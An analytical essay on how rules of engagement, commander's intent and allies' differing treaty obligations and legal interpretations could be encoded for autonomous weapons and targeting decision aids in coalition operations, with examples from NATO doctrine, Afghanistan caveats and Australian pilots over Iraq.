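# Encoding Rules of Engagement for Autonomous Systems in Coalition Operations

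## What rules of engagement and commander's intent are

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a competent authority that authorise or limit the use of force in a military operation. They combine law, policy and military aims, and they range from the general (whether a force may attack at all) to the specific (whether a ship may fire warning shots). Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which subordinates use to guide their decisions when the plan no longer fits. Officers write both for people to read, but armed forces now also use weapons that select their own targets and software that advises on targets. These systems need an encoding, which is a version of the written rule that a machine can execute, together with the definitions it relies on. Encoding is harder in a coalition because allies' rules differ.

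Outsiders rarely see real ROE, because states generally classify them at the same level as the operation plan. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers an unclassified menu of model rules that any nation can use for training or operations. A British, a Canadian, an Australian and an American officer drafted it with the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a later guide of the same kind.

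NATO keeps its own ROE guidance in a Military Committee document, MC 362. *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement* (Lin, 2014) dates MC 362/1 to 30 June 2003. The previous edition of the alliance's operations doctrine, *AJP-3 Edition C Version 1*, still lists that version. The current edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), cites a successor, MC 362/2, as the guidance on developing, implementing and applying ROE. It describes ROE as directives that define "the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner for the use of force".

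### From the law down to the soldier's card

The top layer is law, including each nation's own law and the law of armed conflict, the international law that governs conduct in war (also called international humanitarian law). ROE must stay within the law but are often stricter than it. Much of the added restriction comes from political direction. For example, a government may accept less harm to civilians than the law allows, or keep its soldiers out of police work. Sometimes ROE repeat the law for emphasis. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, commanders may issue rules that reinforce the ban on destroying religious or cultural property.

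Targeting directives work alongside ROE. They contain the no-strike and restricted target lists and may set limits on collateral damage. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy also includes tactical directives, which regulate particular types of mission or restrict particular weapon systems.

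Most soldiers never read the full rules of engagement and get a card instead. Under the model card for armed conflict that Cole and colleagues provide, soldiers must fire only aimed shots, use no more force than they need to neutralise a threat, shout a warning if time permits, and minimise incidental injury to civilians. The card has no full test for weighing civilian harm against military gain and no list of acceptable ways to identify a target. Cole and colleagues state that cards are no substitute for training, so much of what the rules mean in practice is not on the card.

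### What a rule looks like, and who may change it

The Sanremo Handbook sorts its rules into numbered series, with lettered options in each. Rule 30A reads: "Attack on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within (SPECIFY area) is permitted." The staff must fill in the capitalized blank for each operation. A companion rule, 31A, reads: "Identification of a target must be by visual means." If that is too strict, the staff can choose rule 31C, which lets them require any number or combination of thirteen means of identification, from thermal imaging to flight path correlation.

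Under the Sanremo approach, commanders who find no rule on an action must assume that they have no authority to take it, except to defend themselves and their unit. However, ships and aircraft need no rule to exercise their ordinary freedoms of navigation and overflight, and troops may use direct fire or observed indirect fire unless a rule restricts it. Readers therefore need to know which default applies to each action.

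Operations staff usually lead the drafting of ROE, with support from legal and policy advisers. National authorities approve the rules, or the governing body of an international organisation does so with national agreement. In NATO that body is the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments. It authorises the ROE when it approves the operation plan, and only it can authorise changes, though a commander at any level may request one. Subordinate commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them. A senior commander may also "retain" a rule, which then stays inactive until that commander explicitly approves its use for a single case or for a set period, area or mission.

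Cole and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an invented naval operation, Restore Stability, which enforces UN sanctions against a country called Alpha. The force starts with eight rules. Rule 24B permits disabling fire to make ships comply with the sanctions, but the operation's commander keeps the authority to use it. The commander of the whole multinational force keeps authority over another rule, on boarding ships that do not comply. Then a neighbouring country, Bravo, begins harassing the force and letting smugglers use its waters. The operation's commander asks to add rule 20D, which permits deadly force against those who use force to interfere with the mission, and rule 50F, which permits entry into Bravo's territorial sea. The superior commander grants 20D but refuses 50F because the UN Secretary-General has diplomacy under way, which no observation of the ships in the area would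 have revealed.

Each message in the exchange restates the full list of rules in force, so commanders only need to keep the latest one. The sample reply contains an error, however, because its opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, which the force already had, while its list of new rules has 20D. An officer would see at once what the sender meant, but software that took its rules from such messages would need a way to detect the mismatch and request clarification.

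### What the commander's intent adds

None of these rules specifies which ships matter most or when the job is done, because Cole and colleagues deliberately leave missions, tasks and tactical instructions to operation orders. ROE mostly permit and limit actions, while the commander's intent sets out what the force is trying to achieve.

NATO calls the commander's intent the foundation of an operation's design. It prescribes no format for the intent, but commanders generally give a purpose and one or more objectives. The purpose matters most when events depart from the plan, because a subordinate who understands it can carry on without new orders or exploit an unexpected success. Intent is part of a wider philosophy that NATO calls mission command, in which superiors set the outcome they want and leave the method to those closest to the action. For instance, a captain in Restore Stability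 might have permission to fire on a suspect ship but let it pass, because a chase would pull the warship away from the harbour where most of the smuggling happens. According to NATO, mission command depends on mutual trust and a common culture within the force, which can't be programmed into a machine.

However, a commander's intent can contain limits as well as aims. Cole and colleagues note that a commander may use a statement of intent to impose stricter standards than the law requires, such as a ban on any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage. NATO wants every statement of intent to address the protection of civilians. Anyone who encodes an intent only as goals may therefore omit a prohibition.

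### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of the law of armed conflict recur in almost every set of ROE.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers must distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and target only the former. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants are also protected once they surrender or can no longer fight because of wounds or sickness.

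Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The comparison depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, not on the actual damage.

The principle of precautions in attack requires constant care to spare civilians. Planners must take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, such as choosing a different weapon or method, and must give an effective warning where circumstances permit.

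In self-defence, "proportional" force is no greater in nature, duration and scope than the defender needs. Cole and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with proportionality in attack, which is a different test.

### Autonomous weapons and decision aids

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. A decision aid is software that recommends or filters targets or actions while a person makes the decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). By its definition, an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Mines, some loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships against missiles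 meet that definition, whether or not they use AI. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen, does not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that no one can agree on what the term "autonomous weapon" means, even as the Pentagon pushes to integrate AI into weapons.

Autonomous weapons and decision aids both need encoded rules, but for different reasons. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* records that US policy requires the people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to follow the applicable ROE. After activation, though, nobody has to consult the ROE before each strike. According to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Unless the operator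 does so, the weapon's only limits are those that engineers built in or the user set at launch. With a decision aid, a person still decides, but from the options on the screen. If the software lacks an entry from the no-strike list or applies outdated rules, its user may approve a target that the ROE forbid or never see one that they allow.

Vestner argues that ROE are well suited to regulating both kinds of military AI. He observes that policymakers want such regulation to be holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible. ROE already combine political, military and legal considerations and could include ethical ones. Staffs can write them for a particular use of a particular system. They usually come with a scheme that sets out who at each level of command may change which parameters, so the rules can be changed as events develop. He suggests that ROE could specify the zone or the tasks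 for which operators may use an AI system, state whether human control must be direct, shared or supervisory, and define when a commander must seek legal advice. They could also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features.

Vestner's case is persuasive but incomplete. ROE exist, commanders know how to use them, and international law offers no specific guidance on military AI that would serve the same purpose. But most of his examples constrain the people using the system. Two constrain the system itself: pre-set instructions to engage or not engage specific targets, and a requirement that it flag unexpected events. He does not explain how to write either in a form that software could execute.

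The ICRC argues that machines may carry out technical tasks, but their human users must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Autonomous weapons complicate the timing of this decision because the user does not know which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. States disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. In the ICRC's view, it begins at activation, the last moment at which a human can assess whether it is lawful. The user must then judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings.

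The targets should therefore be things whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and impact. Armed forces generally do confine autonomous weapons to objects that meet this test, such as warships, military radars and incoming missiles, but people mostly do not meet it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he is stealing for profit but is a lawful target while he is stealing to help the enemy, and a sensor records the same movements whatever his motive. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states read it as surrender and others as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC also wants a new treaty on autonomous weapons, and governments need not accept all of its position, but the example of the thief is hard to answer.

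### The encoding problem

In Rule 30A, "within (SPECIFY area)" is easy to encode because a computer can compare a position with a boundary. "Declared hostile forces" is harder because the amplification that Cole and colleagues attach to the rule includes civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, which raises the earlier problem of the thief's motives. A note to the same series requires every action to comply with the law of armed conflict, so the rule also incorporates that whole body of law by reference.

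Rule 31A looks simpler, but it depends on the meaning of "visual means". The term includes binoculars, telescopes and periscopes. Thermal imaging and electro-optical sensors are listed separately, which suggests that a drone's camera would not satisfy the rule, though the guidance does not say so explicitly. The guidance acknowledges that no checklist of indicators can settle whether there is hostile intent, the threat of imminent attack that justifies self-defence, and forces are asked to use their best judgment.

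That guidance is workable for a trained officer who can consult a legal adviser, but for a machine each rule has to become one or more constraints, conditions that an action must meet before the system may carry it out or recommend it. The constraints rest on predicates, true-or-false statements such as "the target is a combatant", which sensors or people must settle. Whoever writes the encoding has to decide, before the operation and without seeing the case, what will count as meeting each of the drafters' terms and which questions the machine must hand back to a person.

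## Treaties and legal interpretations that differ between allies

In a coalition, a constraint encoded from one country's reading of the law may be right for that country but unlawful for an ally, because the two have joined different treaties or read a shared rule differently. Legal interoperability means managing these differences so that partners can operate together while each obeys its own law.

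Allies share most of the law. Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and much of what later treaties added also binds states as customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as legally required. Goddard (2017), a Royal Navy barrister, therefore warns in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* against overstating treaty gaps between allies. Goddard counted 21 NATO members that had joined both Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the ban on anti-personnel mines and the ban on cluster munitions, while the United States had joined none of the four.

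### Treaties that only some allies have joined

Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, contains most of the treaty rules on how states may fight each other. The United States and Turkey are the only NATO members not party to it, according to law professor Michael Schmitt's primer *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, Lieber Institute at West Point, 2024). The United States accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law, so not being a party matters mainly for the articles it rejects.

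One of these is Article 56, which forbids attacks on dams, dikes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release water or radiation that causes severe civilian losses. The United States relies on distinction and proportionality instead, and its Law of War Manual lists reasons for attacking such sites, including cutting off electricity to military users. An encoding for a state bound by the article needs a constraint that blocks these attacks, with the article's narrow exceptions, before the system weighs harm against advantage, while an American encoding can go straight to that weighing.

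The rules on the natural environment differ in a similar way. The protocol bans methods of warfare that an attacker expects to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to it, whatever the value of the target. The United States prohibits only damage that is clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage, so it permits more damage when the target is more valuable.

The software would need to record more than whether a state is a party to the protocol, because the parties' obligations can differ. The protocol bans reprisals against civilians, for example, but Britain declared that it might take otherwise prohibited measures against an enemy that seriously and deliberately attacks civilians, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government.

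The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines that their victims set off. Five NATO members near Russia have recently left it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) dates the withdrawal notices of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to 27 June 2025, Finland's to 10 July and Poland's to 20 August. Each took effect six months later. Lebanon has since joined, and 162 countries remain bound, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Anyone who encodes Ukraine's obligations must therefore decide whether to treat the treaty as still binding on Ukraine.

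The United States never joined the mine convention, but a 2022 policy kept its practice close to the treaty outside the Korean peninsula. On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025) replaced that policy with interim guidance that has no geographic limits. Combatant commanders may now approve mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances if the mines self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates them. The guidance leaves further limits to the ROE for each operation.

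The mine ban can be encoded as a single line that removes anti-personnel mines from the weapons a force may use or recommend. Canada still needs that line, but Estonia could delete it from 27 December 2025, when its withdrawal from the treaty took effect. A withdrawal does not take effect if the departing state is in an armed conflict when the six-month notice period ends, so software that looks up a partner's treaty status has to check for this as well as the date.

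The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bomblets over an area, many of which fail to explode and endanger civilians later. It had 112 parties in September 2025, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor* (2025). Lithuania had left on 6 March that year. The treaty's presidency called the decision unprecedented in its *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2025), and at least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025). Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the CCM* (2024) explains that withdrawal from the convention has the same six-month notice period and the same exception for armed conflict.

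The United States is also outside this treaty and is buying new cluster munitions. Two members of Congress, Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), asked the defence secretary about a reported $210 million purchase of cluster artillery shells. Schmitt writes that since 2018 the United States has restricted itself to cluster munitions that leave no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, but Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States* describes a November 2017 directive that allows use above that rate. An ally that encoded American practice from Schmitt's account might assume a limit that the directive does not impose.

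The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the European Convention on Human Rights mostly affect who is held responsible for a mistake. The ICC may try nationals of a member state wherever they operate, and the United States is not a member. Hungary's previous government gave notice in 2025 that the country would leave the court on 2 June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC* (2026). The United Nations' notice *Hungary* (2026) records that Hungary cancelled the withdrawal on 29 May, four days before it was due to take effect.

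The European Convention on Human Rights binds European allies but not the United States or Canada, and its court in Strasbourg has applied it to European forces abroad. Claerman (2024), in *IHL, IHRL, and Legal Interoperability in International Military Operations*, traces the main cases. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the court held that Britain had a duty to investigate deaths in occupied Basra. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), it rejected Britain's legal basis for detaining a man in Iraq for years without trial. In *Hassan* (2014), it softened that position by interpreting the convention consistently with the law of armed conflict. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), it declined to apply the right to life to the active phase of fighting between states, but it took a wider view of its jurisdiction in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* in July 2025.

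These rulings could require a European ally to record enough data to investigate each death. They also affect any decision aid that plans captures, because some partners have had to avoid handing detainees to American forces.

No treaty yet regulates autonomous weapons as a class. In November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on them but did not decide whether the rules will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

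### Shared rules that allies read differently

Goddard suggests that differences of interpretation cause more trouble than differences between treaties. Differences of interpretation are also harder to spot in an encoding, because two allies can use the same predicate to mean different things.

#### Objects that sustain the war effort

Allies agree on the definition of a military objective. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. Tanks and weapons factories both qualify. The United States also counts "war-sustaining" objects, without which the enemy could not keep up its war effort. Schmitt's examples are the assets through which the Islamic State group sold oil and the Taliban's income from drugs.

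American lawyers argue that attacks on such targets can shorten a war and so spare civilians. Many other states, including other NATO members, consider the link to military operations too remote and doubt that an attack would often bring a definite advantage. The disagreement surfaced among the allies in Afghanistan.

The allies' rules differ in the list of categories that make "the target is a military objective" true. The American list includes some sources of revenue, which most allies leave out. This difference also affects other lines of the rules. Suppose a missile launcher stands beside an oil depot whose revenue funds the enemy's war. Any ally may attack the launcher, but one that regards the depot as civilian must count damage to it as incidental harm when judging proportionality. The American reading also creates a practical problem, because almost any profitable business could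 help sustain a war, and someone must define in the software where the category ends.

#### Civilians who take part in hostilities

The allies share the rule on direct participation in hostilities but disagree about what it covers. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on it, and the United States and some other states rejected parts of that guidance. Schmitt identifies three disputes, each of which changes a different line of the encoded rules.

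| Line of the encoding | ICRC guidance | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which acts count | Acts with a close causal link to the harm; making improvised bombs does not count | Also acts that effectively and substantially contribute to the enemy's ability to fight; making such bombs in the area of operations counts |
| When protection returns | After each specific act | After a recurring series of acts ends |
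| Which members of an armed group are targets at any time | Those with a continuous combat function | All members of a hostile non-state armed group |

Denmark's military manual follows the ICRC on the last point. The United States objects that the ICRC's approach creates a "revolving door", in which a fighter regains protection after every attack, and gives members of armed groups more protection than American soldiers have.

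Suppose a man has planted a roadside bomb every Monday for a month and is at home on Wednesday. If he has no continuing role in an armed group, an encoding of the ICRC's guidance treats him as a protected civilian until he sets out again. An American encoding may still treat him as a target, but it has to recognise him from one week to the next, so a mistaken identification on the first Monday could endanger the wrong man for a month. The ICRC's version needs less memory, but it has to determine whether he has a "continuous combat function", a role in an organisation that a camera can't observe.

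#### What to presume in doubt

Under Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action must presume that the object is not being used that way (quoted in Zwanenburg, 2014, *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations*). Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people.

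Britain accepted the presumption for people, but applies it only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and not so as to override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The American Law of War Manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption. A revision in July 2023 told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. That brought the two positions closer, although Schmitt's later primer still lists the treatment of doubt among the subtle differences between the United States and its partners.

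Here the encoding needs a third value, "unknown", beside true and false, and a rule for handling it. An engineer who omits that rule still makes a choice, because code that blocks attacks only on confirmed civilians leaves every unidentified person as a possible target. The encoding also needs a certainty threshold. A classifier may report a 90% probability that a building is a command post, but none of these texts specifies whether that is enough. Goddard gives the example of a coalition that agrees to target members of an armed group but never specifies how certain its forces must be. People can work under such an agreement for a whole campaign, but software needs a threshold or a person to make the decision.

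### Helping an ally do what one may not do oneself

A state can break the law by helping another state break it. The general test is in Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an influential but non-binding text. As Goddard explains it, the help must contribute significantly to the wrongful act, though it need not be essential, the helper must know the circumstances of the act, and the act must be unlawful for both states. Logistics, shared intelligence and the use of a base can all count as help.

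Lawyers disagree about how much an assisting state must know to be responsible for its ally's wrongful act. The Commission's commentary requires that the state intend to facilitate the act, which critics consider too restrictive. Goddard notes that, on one reading, a state that doesn't ask what its ally is doing bears no responsibility.

Article 16 applies only if the act would be unlawful for both states, so on its own it would let a state that has renounced a weapon help an ally that has not. Weapons treaties close this gap by banning assistance themselves. The mine convention does so, but Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Montenegro, Britain and Poland (before it left) declared that their forces could still give indirect support to partners that use mines.

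The cluster munition convention also bans assistance, but its Article 21 allows parties to take part in military cooperation and operations with non-parties that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Each party must notify those governments of its own obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons. A party may not use cluster munitions itself, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is within its exclusive control.

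The scope of "assistance" remains contested. Zwanenburg cites a debate in the Netherlands in which several members of parliament disagreed with the government and argued that the ban also covers letting cluster munitions cross the country.

### When one ally's sensor feeds another's weapon

The 2001 articles on state responsibility do not mention shared software, so lawyers have to reason from the general tests. For example, a Dutch drone might automatically send target coordinates to an American artillery battery. The Netherlands has joined Additional Protocol I and the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

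In the first case, the battery fires cluster shells. Article 16 does not apply to the Dutch, because the shells are lawful for the Americans. The convention's own ban on assistance might apply, but Article 21 probably protects the Dutch if they send only a position and the battery chooses the shell. They could lose that protection if their software also picks the munition, because an automatic request for the most effective shell available could amount to an express request for cluster munitions. A cautious Dutch encoding would remove cluster munitions from the list of munitions its software may request.

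Now suppose that the battery fires ordinary shells at an oil depot, which the Americans regard as a war-sustaining object. The same customary definition of a military objective binds both countries, but they disagree about what it means. If a court adopted the narrower reading, the strike would be unlawful for both, and Article 16 could apply to the Dutch even though their ally considered the strike lawful. A partner that helps with a disputed target therefore takes a legal risk that a difference between treaties would not create. The Dutch could limit this risk by attaching a condition to their data that forbids its use against such targets, but the American system would have to read the condition and apply it.

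Software also affects what those who assist a strike know about it. A company or ministry that supplied a general image classifier years earlier will rarely know about a particular strike, but a crew that sends live data to a named mission usually will. A shared screen that shows how the partner is using the data makes it harder to claim ignorance.

Data fusion complicates this further. Hill (2020), in *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, describes how NATO could use AI to combine surveillance data from alliance and national sources. Hill, the alliance's legal adviser until that year, found no agreed transatlantic approach to many legal questions about data. If one track combines readings from five countries' sensors, each country may be unable to tell whether its own contribution was significant. Each item of data would need a label that records its origin and stays attached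 after the data is merged.

An ally whose contribution goes beyond assistance and forms an element of the unlawful act itself is jointly responsible for that act. Its conduct is judged by its own obligations, whatever its partner's law permits. When a battery commander checks the Dutch coordinates and decides to fire, a human decision separates the sensor from the attack. If Dutch personnel instead run the software that identifies the target, and an American autonomous weapon fires on the result without further human action, the Dutch contribution looks much more like part of the attack. The legal question is unsettled, but it gives states a reason to care where in the chain a person makes the decision.

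A state would probably remain responsible for the crew even if it placed them under an ally's command. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands responsible for Dutch troops in Iraq who were under British operational control, partly because the Netherlands had kept its own rules on the use of force. Individuals face a separate risk, since the ICC can also try people who aid a war crime in order to facilitate it.

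### How allies manage the differences

Goddard finds four reasons why allies reach different legal positions. They may have different obligations, or they may interpret the same obligation differently. They may also apply an agreed rule differently, for instance by disagreeing about whether a particular building meets the definition of a military objective, or how much civilian harm is proportionate. Lastly, they differ in how much risk they will accept of later being judged wrong. A European government risks a binding judgment from the European Court of Human Rights. A state that has joined only the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mainly risks a ruling by the UN's Human Rights Committee, whose findings are influential but not formally binding.

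An engineer can look up a treaty, and a legal adviser can usually state a national interpretation. Differences in how allies apply the law and how much risk they accept are much harder to write down, and Goddard warns that they may not be "known—or even knowable—in advance" of an operation. Engineers encoding the rules cannot wait for a case to arise and then argue about it, as human staffs can.

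Coalitions can respond in two broad ways, which Zwanenburg calls "maximalist" and "minimalist". Under the first, every member follows a common set of rules that takes the strictest national position on each point. This is simple, but it stops some members from doing things they consider lawful, even when no stricter partner would be responsible. Under the second, each member follows its own law. This keeps more options open, but commanders find it harder to predict what each contingent will do, and states find it harder to control conduct for which they may be responsible as their forces become more integrated. Most coalitions settle between the two. In NATO, members agree on a common plan, then add national caveats or use a red card to refuse particular tasks.

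Goddard objects to common rules because states may still interpret them differently and may not trust each other's decisions. Shared software would remove some of that variation, since the same code gives the same answer to the same inputs. But the inputs include predicates such as "takes a direct part in hostilities", and analysts from two allies could apply different standards to that predicate even if both states had approved all the code. Under national rules, the software would need something like the matrix that coalition staffs already draw up to record each state's position on likely issues, and combining the entries by computer is a separate problem. Goddard notes that coalition forces used such matrices in Iraq.

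Schmitt considers the situation "more manageable than it may seem at first glance". NATO has long experience accommodating different legal frameworks, its lawyers meet regularly, and the United States accepts many of the rules in treaties it has not joined. The United States is usually in the minority on disputed points but seldom alone. Hill's account of NATO's practice supports this view, since the alliance expects each member to act lawfully under its own body of law and does not require a common one.

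That record is good evidence about coalitions of people but weaker evidence about shared autonomous systems, because the accommodation Schmitt describes depends on legal advisers who can talk to each other before a strike. He also cautions that states' legal positions can change "rather precipitously". In his October 2024 primer, he described the gap between American mine policy and the mine convention as narrow, "at least for the time being". Fourteen months later, the United States had dropped the geographic limits in its policy and three Baltic allies had left the treaty. A legal adviser could learn of those changes from the news, but a deployed system would keep applying the old settings until someone replaced them.

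## National caveats, autonomy policies and military cultures

Allies that have joined the same treaties and interpret them the same way may still give their forces different orders. Australia's rules for the 2003 invasion of Iraq included bans based on law and bans based on policy. According to official statements in the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement*, Australian forces could not use anti-personnel mines because Australia had joined the mine convention, or cluster munitions because the government had decided against them. An encoding would remove both from the same list of permitted weapons, but the government could have lifted the ban on cluster munitions with a new order, while the ban on mines would have lasted until Australia left the treaty. The software should therefore record where each ban comes from and who may change it.

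A national caveat is a restriction that a country places on the use of its forces in a multinational operation. *Fighting against allies* (2014), a thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, reports that caveats had become more common over the previous twenty years and links them to security crises in Rwanda, Bosnia and Kosovo.

### How officers declare and enforce a caveat

*Comparing Caveats*, by the political scientists Saideman and Auerswald, gives the fullest account of how caveats work. It draws on interviews with about 85 senior officials and officers from countries in the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. A government normally tells the other contingents and the organisation running the operation about its official caveats. Many are simple bans on entering a certain area, firing unless fired upon, or taking part in a certain type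 of operation. NATO's planners expected caveats and wrote the plan for Afghanistan broadly enough that nations could opt out of particular missions or rules of engagement.

Each contingent also designated an officer to hold its red card, the power to refuse a coalition task on the nation's behalf. Suppose ISAF headquarters asks a contingent to support a raid outside its usual province. The red card holder checks the request against instructions from home. If they forbid it, the officer tells the multinational chain of command that the contingent will not take part, and the commander has to find someone else or change the plan. Sometimes the instructions leave the choice to the senior national officer on the spot, who is usually the red card holder. Quite often the officer has to call the capital, which takes time and can start an argument both there and in the field.

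Other caveats are never recorded in the coalition's files. Governments are less open about their unofficial restrictions, and allies may discover them only during a crisis. Saideman and Auerswald also describe "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves because they expect a political backlash at home. Governments do not order these restrictions, so their ministries could not supply a list of them.

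Kosovo shows how hard it is to know whether a list of caveats is complete. In March 2004, rioters burned churches there and no troops could intervene for 48 hours. SpaceWar's *NATO Afghan Caveats Harmful* reports that the American diplomat Daniel Fried blamed caveats for the delay and said NATO had since eliminated them in Kosovo. But officers told Saideman and Auerswald that violence in the town of Mitrovica in 2008 may have revealed caveats that some members had never stated.

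An engineer can fairly easily turn a written caveat about places or types of task into a constraint, although combining several nations' caveats by computer is harder. The red card, however, is a decision that someone makes about a particular request, sometimes on instructions that the coalition never sees, so a shared system would have to wait for that person's answer. If the system treated the absence of a written caveat as consent, it would be wrong in the cases that caused trouble in Kosovo.

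### What caveats did in Afghanistan

NATO had only approximate figures for the number of national caveats in Afghanistan. In 2006, General James Jones, then the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, wanted to eliminate 50 main caveats, according to Reuters' *Restrictions on NATO troops in Afghanistan* (2006). Alliance officials said there were "scores" and asked governments for up-to-date lists. Saideman and Auerswald put the number of known restrictions between 50 and 80, based on statements by Jones in 2006 and by his headquarters' chief of staff in 2008. In early 2009, nearly half of the force of more than 60,000 troops from 42 nations had some form of caveat, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

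These counts are a poor guide to how much each caveat mattered, because every caveat adds one to the total whatever its effect on operations. Germany had about 3,500 troops in the relatively calm north, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that most of them did not leave their armoured vehicles on patrol or their bases at night. Another country would not carry other nations' troops in its aircraft, according to one of Reuters' alliance sources.

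Some restrictions did not look like caveats. According to Reuters, some allies promised a number of flying hours per month "subject to availability", and NATO commanders then found all too often that the aircraft were unavailable. A coalition database would record such an aircraft as temporarily out of service, even though a ministry was really keeping it from flying.

General John Craddock, who succeeded Jones, thought caveats became dangerous as they accumulated. Each seemed reasonable at first, but together they "start to sink the ship", he said in the Associated Press' *In war-by-coalition, allies can be 'first enemy'* (2009). Saideman and Auerswald go further, arguing that caveats and troop shortages together gave insurgents breathing room and forced the United States to nearly double its troops in Afghanistan in 2009. Their argument is plausible, but it does not separate the effects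 of the caveats from those of the shortages. Much of the other evidence comes from commanders who wanted the caveats lifted. A count of the missions that ISAF changed or dropped because of caveats would be more informative.

Saideman and Auerswald are more convincing on where caveats come from. They expected coalition governments to impose more caveats, because parties reluctant to send troops can demand conditions for agreeing. Presidents, and prime ministers whose party governs alone, can decide by themselves how much freedom to give a commander, so their own past experience matters more. The cases of Canada, France and Germany fitted this account better than explanations based on public opinion, the level of threat or strategic culture.

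The three countries also changed at different times. Canada began with fairly tight restrictions but had become one of the more flexible contributors by 2009. France loosened its rules too, while Germany remained at the restrictive end. A new cabinet can thus change what a contingent may do even if the law and the enemy stay the same, so an encoded caveat needs a date and the name of the issuing authority.

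### Australian pilots over Iraq

The best-known case of aircrew applying national rules to an ally's target list comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A year later, Squadron Leader Daryl Pudney told the Sun-Herald, an Australian newspaper, that he and other Hornet pilots had repeatedly broken off attacks assigned by the American-dominated headquarters. The paper reported that they refused to drop bombs on up to 40 missions. In most of its examples, what the pilot found at the target did not match the preflight briefing.

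According to Pudney, each pilot confirmed in the air that the aircraft was over the right place, then used a drill from training to check the attack against the Australian rules of engagement. If the pilots were "not 100 per cent sure" that the target was a valid military target under their own specifications, they did not drop their bombs. The pilots made most of these decisions, and commanders made the others.

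The figures for aborted missions are rough and rest on Pudney's recollection. The Australian War Memorial's *Australians in Iraq 2003* counts 350 combat sorties over Iraq by the fourteen Australian Hornets. If each aborted mission was one of those sorties, 40 would be about one in nine. But the newspaper also reported that each of 14 pilots aborted three or four bombing runs, which would make 42 to 56, and Pudney put it at "once to half a dozen times" per pilot.

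The headline claim that the pilots "defied" American orders is even weaker. According to a repost of the story, *Aussie Pilots Defied US* (2004), the Sun-Herald could not confirm that American commanders objected or that American pilots later bombed the same targets. Jim Wallace, a former commander of Australia's special forces, explained in 2005 that a national commander keeps the right to decide whether Australian forces carry out a task. On that view, the pilots were using an authority the coalition had already accepted.

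It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the rules. Pudney would not discuss individual missions, so a given abort could reflect Australian law, government policy, stricter training or an outdated briefing that would have stopped any careful pilot. The reports give no abort rate for American crews, so there is no way to tell how unusual one in nine was.

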